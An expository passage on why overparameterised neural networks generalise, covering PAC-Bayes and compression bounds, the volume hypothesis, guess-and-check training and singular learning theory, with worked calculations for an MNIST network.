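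The example has limited relevance to the MNIST network. A ReLU perceptron can represent parity functions, but Gastpar and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent learns them only for specific architectures. The theorem also requires fewer examples than input bits. With somewhat more random examples than bits, usually only one parity function fits. MNIST has 60,000 images with 784 pixels each.

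In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the trade-off to other classes of functions. For any class with a large VC dimension, they construct a set of functions and matching sources of data. If an algorithm picks from this set whenever a member fits, every estimate is off by at least 25 points with probability at least 1/6, averaged over the sources. The result holds only when the number of examples is below the square root of the VC dimension, and for the MNIST network that square root is at most about 5,500. They list as an open question what happens when the number of examples is between the square root and the VC dimension itself.

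They also prove that a tight bound does exist when an algorithm's test error changes little after several training examples are removed. This is because one can train without those examples, count the errors on them and use the result to estimate the test error after training on the full set. But this is again a measurement on held-out data and does not explain generalisation.

The paper's general criterion, according to its abstract, relates the existence of tight bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss. This variance measures how much the test error differs between all the sources that could have produced a given training set. In the parity example, the test error can be either 0 or 50% for the same training set, so no estimate based on that set can be reliable. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) takes a complementary approach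 and measures how much the probability of arriving at particular weights varies from one training set to another.

### Stability of ReLU networks

Nagarajan and Kolter suggested the stability of the training method as an alternative to uniform convergence. Stability is about how much the learned function changes when one training example changes. It does not involve testing each function on every other training set, so the altered sets do not rule it out.

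Applying stability to deep networks has been difficult. Bounds for stochastic gradient descent usually become vacuous when there are many more steps than examples, which is when one expects interpolation. In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) avoid counting steps and study ReLU perceptrons without biases that fit all the training examples with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

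El Harzli and colleagues prove that such a network is stable if its early layers produce a stable signal and the next layer is nearly rank one, meaning that it passes on little more than a single weighted sum of its inputs. Fitting the data keeps this sum away from zero, because a weak signal would need large weights in the later layers. Small changes in the signal then cannot easily reverse the network's answer. Without such a layer, the later layers can destroy the stability, as their example shows.

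The theorem explains how the later layers preserve stability, but assumes that the early layers are stable. It also assumes that training finds the smallest weights overall, although the known results for gradient descent guarantee only a stationary point. The stability bound can also grow exponentially with depth.

### What the theorems rule out

In Gastpar and colleagues' overparameterised setting, no single formula can explain generalisation accurately for all training algorithms and all sources of data. Two-sided uniform convergence over a fixed set of learned functions also cannot explain generalisation wherever training behaves as in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples. It is unsettled how far ordinary networks resemble those examples. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite both meaningful negative results and positive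 indications, and consider it unclear whether uniform convergence can explain generalisation in practical networks.

The theorems do not rule out one-sided bounds, sets of functions that depend on the training data, substitutes or stability. They also allow bounds that are tight only under stated conditions. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for the overparameterised setting specify either the sources of data for which it should be tight or a restriction on the training algorithm.

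An assumption about the data needs its own justification. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown function f on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. We know only that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these values, but the first predicts f(0) = 0 and the second f(0) = 9. The first belongs to the class of straight lines a₁x + a₀ and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, each of which has 361 members. A bound that counts functions would therefore give the same guarantee for either class, if that class had been fixed in advance. Preferring the straight line requires an assumption that comes from neither the three observations nor the size of the class.

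## Bounds that weigh networks by a prior

A prior is a probability distribution over networks that we fix before seeing the training data. If we prefer the straight line to its rival before seeing the three values, we give it more weight in the prior.

The union bound can use these numbers directly. In the earlier version, each of K functions had an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, but the shares don't have to be equal. If a function h has prior probability P(h), let its share be P(h)·δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test error of h exceeds its training error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to P(h)·δ gives the margin for h. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every function satisfies

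test error of h ≤ training error of h + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) proves this countable-hypothesis bound in the same way. The bound holds for any list of functions, even an infinite one. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, a function with a prior probability of one in a million has a margin of 1.2 percentage points, however many other functions the network can compute. The bound is valid for any prior, even one unrelated to how training picks a network, but a badly chosen prior makes the margin wide.

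### The PAC-Bayes inequality

If the weights are real numbers and the prior is continuous, every setting of the weights has probability zero and so an infinite margin. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, avoids this by using a distribution Q over networks instead of a single network. To classify each image, one draws a new set of weights at random from Q and uses that network. The literature calls P the prior and Q the posterior, but *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) warns against confusing them with the prior and posterior of Bayesian inference. Q can be any distribution and does not have to follow from P by Bayes' rule.

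The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q is from P:

KL(Q‖P) = average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q,

where q and p are the densities of the two distributions. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a weight has prior mean μ₀ and variance λ, and Q gives it mean μ and variance s (both distributions being normal), it contributes

½·( ln(λ/s) + s/λ − 1 + (μ − μ₀)²/λ ).

A weight that keeps its prior distribution adds nothing to the KL divergence from the prior. Narrowing its distribution around the prior mean to a tenth of the prior's standard deviation adds 1.8 nats. For independent weights, the total divergence is the sum of each weight's divergence.

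Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, state the inequality in this form:

kl(ê‖e) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where kl(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Here ê is the average training error of networks drawn from Q, e is their average test error, and n is the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the inequality holds for all distributions Q at once. Q can therefore depend on the training data, but P must be chosen independently of it. Since kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)², the inequality implies the simpler but looser bound e ≤ ê + √(right-hand side / 2).

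The proof has four steps:

1. Take one fixed network. Its training error is the share of "wrong" results in n independent tosses. One can show that the average of exp(n·kl(training error‖test error)) over all training sets is at most 2√n.
2. Average this quantity over networks drawn from P as well. Because P does not depend on the training set, the double average is still at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the average over P is at most 2√n/δ.
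3. Switch from P to Q. For any function φ of the weights, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P. Using n·kl as φ bounds the average of n·kl under Q by KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).
4. Because kl is convex, its value at the average errors is no greater than its average value. Dividing by n gives the inequality.

Suppose the divergence is 5,000 nats (about 900 bytes), there are 55,000 examples and δ is 0.05. The right-hand side is then (5,000 + 9.1)/55,000 = 0.091. If the networks drawn from Q make no training errors, the left-hand side is −ln(1 − e), so the test error is at most 1 − exp(−0.091), or 8.7%. If their training error is 2.8%, solving the inequality numerically gives an upper bound of 15.8% on the test error, while the simpler version gives 24.1%.

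### Noisy perceptrons

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used the inequality to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with many more weights than examples. They trained ReLU perceptrons to distinguish MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images and 20 passes of stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The trained networks made almost no errors on the training images.

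They then searched for a good Q near the trained weights. The prior was a normal distribution centred on the random starting weights, with the same variance λ for every weight. Q was also normal, but each weight had its own variance and its own mean, which started at the trained value. At each of 200,000 steps, they added random noise with these variances to the weights and computed the logistic loss on the training images. They then took a gradient step on the means, the variances and λ to reduce the sum of this loss and the square-root margin. Minimising the margin moves every variance towards λ and every mean towards the weight's random starting value, and the loss limits this where noise would worsen the fit. After the search, they rounded λ to a value from a list fixed in advance, with a small correction for the choice, and evaluated the tighter kl form. They estimated the training error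 of Q from 150,000 random draws.

Langford and Caruana had earlier tested how much noise each weight could tolerate on its own. Their method worked for a network with two hidden units, but in a large network most single weights have almost no effect.

| Hidden units | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, noisy network | Divergence (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
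| 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 300-300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 600-600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 1,200-1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 600-600-600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

Each bound holds with a probability of 96.5%. The bounds are roughly five to six times the noisy networks' test errors, but far below the error rate of guessing. For comparison, Dziugaite and Roy computed a path-norm bound for a perceptron with 600 hidden units, which became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data.

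In the first network, the divergence of 5,144 nats averages 0.011 nats for each of the 471,000 weights. The same total would be enough to fix only about 2,800 weights to within a tenth of the prior's standard deviation. Most of the weights can therefore vary almost as freely as under the prior, and the network still classifies 97% of the images correctly. With random labels, the divergence was 3.7 nats per training image, although writing down a random label takes only 0.69 nats, and the margin alone came to 135 points. The inequality therefore gives different bounds for two networks of the same shape depending on what they have learned, which capacity bounds cannot do.

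The bound handles width less well. Going from 300 to 1,200 units in each of two hidden layers left the test error at 1.5% but raised the bound from 17.0% to 22.3%. Part of this increase may come from counting weights instead of functions. A hidden layer of 600 units can be reordered in 600! ways without changing the function. If the prior treats all these orders alike, accounting for them could reduce the KL divergence in the bound by up to ln(600!), or about 3,200 nats, but Dziugaite and Roy saw no feasible way to compute the reduction. They got much better bounds by centring the prior on the starting weights, which already break the symmetry, than by centring it on zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, from 2025, addresses the same problem for the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks.

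The guarantee covers only the noisy network. The trained network makes about half as many errors, but the average error over Q can be low even if the error at one particular setting of the weights is high. Reducing the noise brings Q closer to the trained network, but the divergence then grows without limit. With true labels, the trained weights were closer to the centre of Q than a typical random draw, so it would be surprising if they did much worse than the weights around them, but the inequality doesn't rule this out.

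### Compressed networks

The countable-hypothesis bound applies to any single network without noise that can be stored in a file. A natural prior gives each network a probability that halves with every extra bit in its file. For a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C, where the second term accounts for marking where the file ends. The uncompressed MNIST network takes up 21 million bits, which again gives a margin of 1,100 points. A useful bound requires a file of about a kilobyte, which gives a margin of 22 points for 60,000 images.

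*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reached non-vacuous values for practical networks by compressing them after training, but describes the bounds as far from tight. On ten-class MNIST the bound was 46%. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, lowered it to 11.6% by building the compression into the training. They kept the random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix A fixed, and trained only a short list of numbers v in

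weights = θ₀ + Av.

For MNIST, v had 1,000 entries. They rounded each entry to one of seven values, which they also trained, and used shorter codes for the more frequent values. The whole file took up 0.38 kilobytes. The random seed that generates θ₀ and A adds nothing to this size, because one can fix it before seeing the data.

That network was convolutional, but Lotfi and colleagues also compared a ReLU perceptron with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each with about 500,000 weights. The convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound, in line with its better test results. When they shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network's bound became worse than that of the perceptron, which does not use the arrangement of the pixels. When they shuffled the labels, every bound was 100%.

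The failure on shuffled labels is unavoidable. Almost all random labellings have no description much shorter than the list of labels itself. A network that fits the labels is a description of them, so it can't be much smaller than the list. Similarly, a lookup table for MNIST has to store at least one digit for each of the 60,000 images, which takes ln 10 nats per image. With no training errors, the kl form then limits −ln(1 − e) to ln 10 plus a small term, so the bound is at least 90%, the table's actual test error. File size therefore distinguishes a network that has learned something from a lookup table.

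The guarantee still applies to the compressed network, not the one people would normally train. Lotfi and colleagues also do not claim that every network that generalises is compressible.

### Priors fitted on part of the data

The prior P must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on others. One can train a network on half of the images, centre P on that network, and use only the other half to compute the training error and the margin. Q may still depend on all the images.

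Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried both kinds of prior on a 784-600-600-10 ReLU perceptron for ten-class MNIST, choosing Q by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. A prior centred on random starting weights gave a bound of 31.6% and a test error of 9.2% for the noisy network. Ordinary training of the same network gives a test error of 1.5%, so keeping the divergence low made the classifier considerably worse. A prior trained on 30,000 images gave a bound of 2.8% and a test error of 2.0%. The best earlier bound they list for this network was 21%. Work on tighter bounds has continued, for instance in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), but *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) still describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

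The 2.8% bound is an impressive guarantee but explains very little. The network at the centre of the trained prior already had a test error of 2.0%, and the second stage of training did not improve on that. The divergence was about 0.001 nats per image, so Q had hardly moved from P. If one had tested the central network on the other 30,000 images and found the same error rate, the kl form of Hoeffding's inequality would have bounded its test error at about 2.2%. Lotfi and colleagues make this objection in general. Their own best bounds with trained priors, such as 1.4% on MNIST, came from keeping Q equal to P, so they were measurements on held-out images. They write that a bound that does no better than such a measurement is "no explanation for generalization at all".

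A data-free prior may not always be enough, because the weights depend partly on chance features of the particular training examples, which can't be built into a prior fixed in advance. *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) constructs a linear classifier that learns from 100 noisy examples with a decreasing learning rate, so the noise in the first few examples affects the weights most. The best data-free prior is the average of Q over all possible training sets, which requires knowing the source of the data, and even with that prior a common variant of the PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous. Using the first 24 examples for the prior and the other 76 for the bound lowers it to about 15%.

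Fitting the prior to the same examples used to compute the bound invalidates step 2 of the proof. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, found that Entropy-SGD fits the prior this way and quickly fits random labels without error. They repaired the bound with differential privacy, a limit on how much any single example can influence the prior. Their numerical bounds assume that the random training process has run long enough to settle.

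### A soft preference for simple functions

Wilson argues that such bounds have already resolved much of the puzzle. On this view, a model that can fit noise can still generalise, as long as it prefers simple functions among those that fit the data. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias because it doesn't exclude the other functions.

The main example is a polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … up to a very high power, fitted by minimising the error on the data plus the sum of γʲ·wⱼ² over every power j, with γ greater than 1. This penalty discourages high powers but still allows them. If the data lie on a line, the fit is close to a line, and if they are pure noise, the polynomial uses the high powers to fit the noise. In Wilson's experiments, a polynomial of order 150 did both. A Gaussian process, a much older type of model, fitted partly wrong labels on CIFAR-10 exactly and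 still generalised reasonably well. Wilson concludes that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models are not peculiar to neural networks. The countable-hypothesis bound makes the argument precise. It implies that a network that fits its training data and compresses to a small file has a low test error, whatever else it could have fitted.

This is a good answer to the claim that the random-label experiment defeats all existing theory. Zhang and colleagues had asked for a formal measure by which such large networks are simple, and compressed file size is one. But the bounds are weaker than Wilson suggests. His example of a surprisingly tight bound, from work with Lotfi and colleagues, is 16.6% on CIFAR-10. That bound used a prior trained on 80% of the training images, with no further training, so by their own argument it explains nothing. Their bound with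 a data-free prior was 58.2%.

A more basic objection is that the bound does not explain where the preference comes from. In the polynomial example, Wilson created it by choosing the penalty. Nobody adds a penalty on file size when training a ReLU perceptron, and the bound takes the file size as given rather than deriving it from the layers, the random starting weights, gradient descent and the images. The question of width shows this gap. Wilson holds that larger networks are more compressible after training and cites Lotfi and colleagues, whose bounds follow double descent in one experiment. But Lotfi and colleagues state that their bounds generally favour smaller networks, which they list as a limitation, and they can only suggest that better compression might reverse this.

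Wilson concedes that why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible functions remains an open question. The proposed answer is that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise far outnumber those that do not, so training is unlikely to find one that generalises poorly.

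## What a randomly chosen fitting network does

A network can be trained without gradients by redrawing all its weights at random until it fits every training example. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this method, which they call guess and check, in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). With at most 32 training images, the resulting networks did about as well on test images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. They therefore proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. Volume here means probability under the distribution the weights are drawn from. If the hypothesis is right, an optimiser doesn't need a special bias towards solutions that generalise well.

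Earlier work hinted at this. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and others trained one convolutional network with eleven gradient methods and two gradient-free methods, and every version generalised far better than a linear model.

### The share of weights that fit

The hypothesis leads to a simple bound. Let V be the probability that a network with random weights fits all n training examples.

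1. Take one setting of the weights, with test error e. It fits n random examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Give it a score of 1/(1 − e)ⁿ if it fits and 0 if it does not. Its average score over all possible training sets is then 1, however large or small e is.
2. The average over all weight settings as well is therefore at most 1. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the training set at hand is one for which the average score of all settings is at most 1/δ.
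3. Only the settings that fit have a score above zero, and they make up a share V of the total. Their own average score is at most 1/(δV).
4. Draw one of them at random. By Markov's inequality again, its score exceeds 1/(δ²V) with probability at most δ.

Taking logarithms gives

−ln(1 − e) ≤ ( ln(1/V) + 2·ln(1/δ) ) / n,

and since e is never larger than −ln(1 − e), the test error is at most about −ln V divided by n. If only one weight setting in 10¹³⁰⁰ fits 60,000 images, then with δ = 0.05 a random fitting network has a test error of at most 4.9%.

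Random labels would have a much smaller share than one in 10¹³⁰⁰. With two classes, the shares of all 2ⁿ possible labellings add up to 1, so the average share is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in 10¹⁸⁰⁶². At that share, the bound is 50%, which is the error rate of guessing.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, reach a similar result by counting guesses. Guess and check needs about 1/V tries to find a network that fits, and all of those networks could be drawn before seeing the data. It therefore chooses from a list of about 1/V functions fixed in advance, and the union bound over that list contributes a term of ln(1/V). They also relate the result to the PAC-Bayes inequality, in which ln(1/V) is the divergence between the prior and the same prior restricted to fitting weights.

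Nobody can measure V for 60,000 images by counting, since that would take 1/V guesses. To explain generalisation with the bound, someone would still have to show why V is so much larger for real labels than for random ones.

### Random weights and simple functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights, and P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f. If every function were equally likely, guess and check would fail, because a function's outputs on the training examples would give no information about its outputs on other inputs.

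Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found in 2019 that P(f) is extremely uneven for ReLU perceptrons that compute Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and answer 0 or 1. They measured a function's complexity K(f) by writing its answers to all possible inputs as one long string and finding how far a standard compression method could shorten it. Roughly,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where a and b do not depend on f. The choice of distribution for the random weights made little difference.

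This showed that random networks are biased towards simple functions, but not that this bias is why trained networks generalise. Testing that requires changing the bias and measuring the effect on generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did so in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (a preprint, later published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They used fully-connected networks with ten layers of 40 units and the S-shaped function tanh in place of the ReLU. Increasing the standard deviation σ of the starting weights eventually makes such a network chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and this weakens the bias. With ReLUs the bias barely changes with σ, so fully-connected ReLU networks would not have been suitable for this experiment.

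The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs of a seven-bit Boolean function, and all reached zero training error. When the target function was simple, networks with σ = 8 made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than networks with σ = 1. When it was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

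Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ, and the preference for simple functions was too weak to offset this, so random weights mostly produced complex ones. At σ = 1, the probability of each function falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rises, so random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. ReLU networks behave almost exactly like those with σ = 1.

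Mingard and colleagues then multiplied the probability of each level of complexity by the chance that functions at that level fit the training data. The result predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, so training behaved much like a random draw from the fitting networks. Mingard and others had already argued in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent is nearly a Bayesian sampler in this sense. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the approximation behind the 2021 argument requires infinitely wide networks. The Boolean experiment avoids that problem, but it covers only 128 inputs.

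### One small network, many large ones

For larger tasks, one can try to prove that V is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues do this by assuming that a narrow teacher network generated the labels. In their main theorem, each weight of the teacher and of the larger network takes one of Q values, including zero, and each value is equally likely when weights are chosen at random.

Consider the 784-512-512-1 network for two classes of digits, and a teacher with only k units in each hidden layer. The large network computes the same function as the teacher if k of its units in each layer copy the teacher's units and ignore all the others. Every weight into a copying unit, and every weight into the output, must then have one particular value: the teacher's, or zero if the weight comes from one of the other units. The weights into the other units can be anything, because nothing that those units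 compute reaches the output. The number of weights that must have the right value is

785k + 513k + 513 = 1,298k + 513,

out of 665,089. Each has the right value with probability 1/Q, so V is at least Q^−(1,298k + 513). With 60,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound derived above gives:

| Teacher's units per hidden layer | Weights that must be right | Bound, 2-bit weights (Q = 4) | Bound, 32-bit weights |
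|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,811 | 4.1% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 3,109 | 6.9% | 68.3% |
| 10 | 13,493 | 26.8% | 99.3% |
| 23 | 30,367 | 50.4% | 100.0% |

So the theorem gives a meaningful guarantee for this network only if its weights are very coarse and the teacher is tiny. Coarse weights are less of a restriction than they seem. Buzaglo and colleagues cite work in which 2-bit weights reduced a large image classifier's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The teacher's size is the greater obstacle, because a teacher with one unit per hidden layer is just a linear classifier, which cannot tell all odd digits from even ones.

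The bound slowly gets worse as the large network gets wider. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this effect by giving every unit an extra multiplier, which switches the unit off when it is zero. For k = 10, the number of weights that must be right falls from 13,493 to 10,000, and the reduction is greater in wider networks. The theorem can therefore explain why extra width does little harm, but not why it helps.

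With real-valued weights, the probability of an exact copy is zero. In *Deep lifts*, Sunil Madhow and Yu-Xiang Wang therefore construct a region of near copies, in which each weight of the small network may vary within a short interval. The extra units stay off because they have strongly negative biases and small weights from the inputs and the copying units. A unit that is off outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can have any permitted value. Additional layers pass on what they receive.

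Suppose that a network of width w and depth d reproduces the true function to within τ/2, and that we draw weights at random from those with which a network of width W and depth D fits the training data to within τ. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which this network is off by more than τ is then at most of order

w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the number of inputs and outputs. A bound based on the VC dimension would have W²D² in the numerator.

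For the MNIST network, the omitted factor makes the bound too large to be useful. The proof has to restrict all 784 × 512 = 401,408 weights on the pixel inputs, whatever the size of the small network, because the extra units must stay off for every possible image. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, each of these weights adds at least ln 786, or 6.7 nats, to −ln V. Dividing the total by 60,000 gives a bound of about 4,500%, and lowering it to 100% would take about 2.7 million images. The proof may overestimate −ln V, because V includes every fitting network and the near copies may be a small part of them.

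Madhow and Wang also allow m wrong labels. To fit each one, they add four ReLU units to the small network, forming a spike narrow enough to miss all the other examples. They then apply the same volume argument to the combined network, and the numerator becomes W·(wD + m)·d. If a share q of the labels is wrong and the depth grows in proportion to the number of examples, the error bound is of order W·q, which is tempered overfitting. But with 512 units per layer, the bound exceeds 100% once more than one label in 512 is wrong, even ignoring the logarithms.

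### Do real data have a small teacher?

The theorems turn a question about the network into one about the data, namely whether a small teacher network could have produced the labels. A teacher with ten units in each hidden layer has 7,971 weights. At 2 bits per weight, such teachers can produce at most 2¹⁵⁹⁴² of the 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible binary labellings of 60,000 images, so assuming that the true labels are among them is a strong claim about handwriting.

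No one knows whether it is true. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, so the size of a perfect teacher is unknown. They instead calculate how small a teacher would have to be to account for the error of existing networks. For ResNet50, a convolutional network with an error of about 25% on the ImageNet photographs, the teacher would have to be about 5% as wide as the network in each layer, with 159,000 weights in all. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists, because ordinary training may be unable to find it.

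An imperfect teacher would be easier to find, and the MNIST network that Lotfi and colleagues compressed to 0.38 kilobytes suggests that good small ones exist. However, in Madhow and Wang's theorem for imperfect teachers, the bound includes the teacher's error multiplied by W. A teacher that is wrong on 1% of images would add at least 512 percentage points to the bound for the MNIST network.

There is some reason to expect a small teacher. If the first hidden layer has k units, the function can depend on only k weighted sums of the pixels, and Buzaglo and colleagues note that many real datasets vary mainly in a limited number of directions. That makes a narrow first layer plausible, but the later layers might still have to compute a complex rule.

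Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, make a related objection to the hypothesis itself. Whether a fitting network generalises depends on the labels of images outside the training set, so the training set and the weights alone cannot determine which regions of weight space generalise well. They consider volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. In their view, the more basic fact is that random weights tend to produce simple functions, and good solutions occupy a large volume as a result if the true function is simple. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why the true function is simple.

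### How volume shrinks near a solution

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes the volume of good weights by a single exponent. Let V(ε) be the probability that random weights have an expected loss within ε of the lowest possible. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m − 1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number and λ is the learning coefficient. The smaller λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks.

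For a loss of a² + b², with two weights a and b, the good weights form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. In general, if the loss rises quadratically in every direction from a single best point, λ is half the number of weights. Now suppose that a and b are the incoming and outgoing weights of one ReLU unit without a bias, the true function is zero, and the inputs are symmetric around zero. The expected squared loss is then proportional to a²b². It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best weights form a cross instead of a point, and λ is only 1/2. If both weights lie between −1 and 1 and the constant of proportionality is 1, the loss is below 0.0001 in 5.6% of the square, compared with 0.008% for a² + b².

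Watanabe proved that for Bayesian prediction, which averages over all networks weighted by how well they fit, the expected excess cross-entropy loss on new examples approaches λ/n as n grows. The proof assumes, among other technical conditions, a smoothness that ReLUs lack. If the 665,089 weights of the two-class MNIST network had a single best point, λ/n would be about 5.5 nats per image with 60,000 images, whereas giving both classes equal probability gives a loss of only 0.69.

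Madhow and Wang's construction implies a much smaller λ. Only the intervals for the small network's weights have to shrink with ε. The region where the extra units stay off remains the same size, so it affects c but not λ. For a teacher with ten units per hidden layer, λ is at most half of 7,971, so λ/n is at most 0.07 nats, however wide the large network is.

But this limit can mislead at realistic sample sizes. With ε = 1/n and n = 60,000, the term λ·ln n in −ln V(ε) is about 44,000 nats, while the same construction gives −ln c a value of at least 2.6 million nats. Unless the true c is much larger than this estimate, the asymptotic formula applies only to training sets far larger than MNIST.

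In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure the volume around a particular trained network by estimating the probability that random weights land in the surrounding region where the network behaves similarly. They interpret the negative logarithm of this probability as the network's information content, and find that it increases as a language model trains. They improve on an earlier estimator, which often gave only a lower bound on the volume, by sampling more often in directions suggested by the gradients. Their method measures only one of the fitting regions that the volume hypothesis compares.

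### Guess and check against gradient descent

The experiments by Chiang and colleagues that started the debate were flawed because they drew the starting weights evenly from an unusually wide range, −1 to 1. Such large weights produce such large scores that the loss is almost zero as soon as the network fits, and gradient descent then practically stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiments with the same small convolutional network, LeNet, and also tried ReLU perceptrons and small residual networks. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and the original range of weights, LeNet networks from guess and check got 82.8% of the test images right, and those from stochastic gradient descent got 83.6%. With a standard choice of starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network leaves its answers unchanged.

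Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images. The networks that generalise best must therefore take up little of the volume, at least with so few training examples.

Guessing is hard to extend beyond a few dozen examples. Pakman and colleagues went further with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and avoids each combination of training and test accuracy in proportion to how often it has visited it. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the strength with which it avoids each one shows how many networks have it. The method required small convolutional networks with weights of +1 or −1, and the longest run still took 645 hours.

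The table shows their results for the basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test error among the networks that fit. The gradient descent runs used all the training images at every step.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 68.3% | 41.2% |
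| 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% | 37.9% | 23.5% |
| 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 32.7% | 23.6% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. They use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and others, who in 2026 used larger training sets and found that typical fitting networks often did as well as trained ones. Measured in percentage points, the advantage shrinks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, but measured as a ratio it shrinks only on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. It is unknown which of these trends continues up to 60,000 images.

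With more training data, a randomly chosen fitting network seems more likely to generalise well. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), Fan, Sandlund and Ko compared networks trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST. All three fit the smallest training set, but the solutions that generalise best occupy little of the volume that fits it, so training on that set is unlikely to find them. As the training set grows, many of the worse solutions no longer fit, and the good ones take up a larger share of the remaining volume.

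The benefit of width is harder to explain by volume. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the networks improved the results of gradient descent, but barely changed the test accuracy of guess and check or its chance of finding a fit. This held for perceptrons too. Extra depth made guess and check worse and did not help gradient descent, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had found that width helped guess and check, but only when they compared networks with a similar loss after dividing their scores by the product of the layers' lengths. The trend reversed when Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the scores can change with the input.

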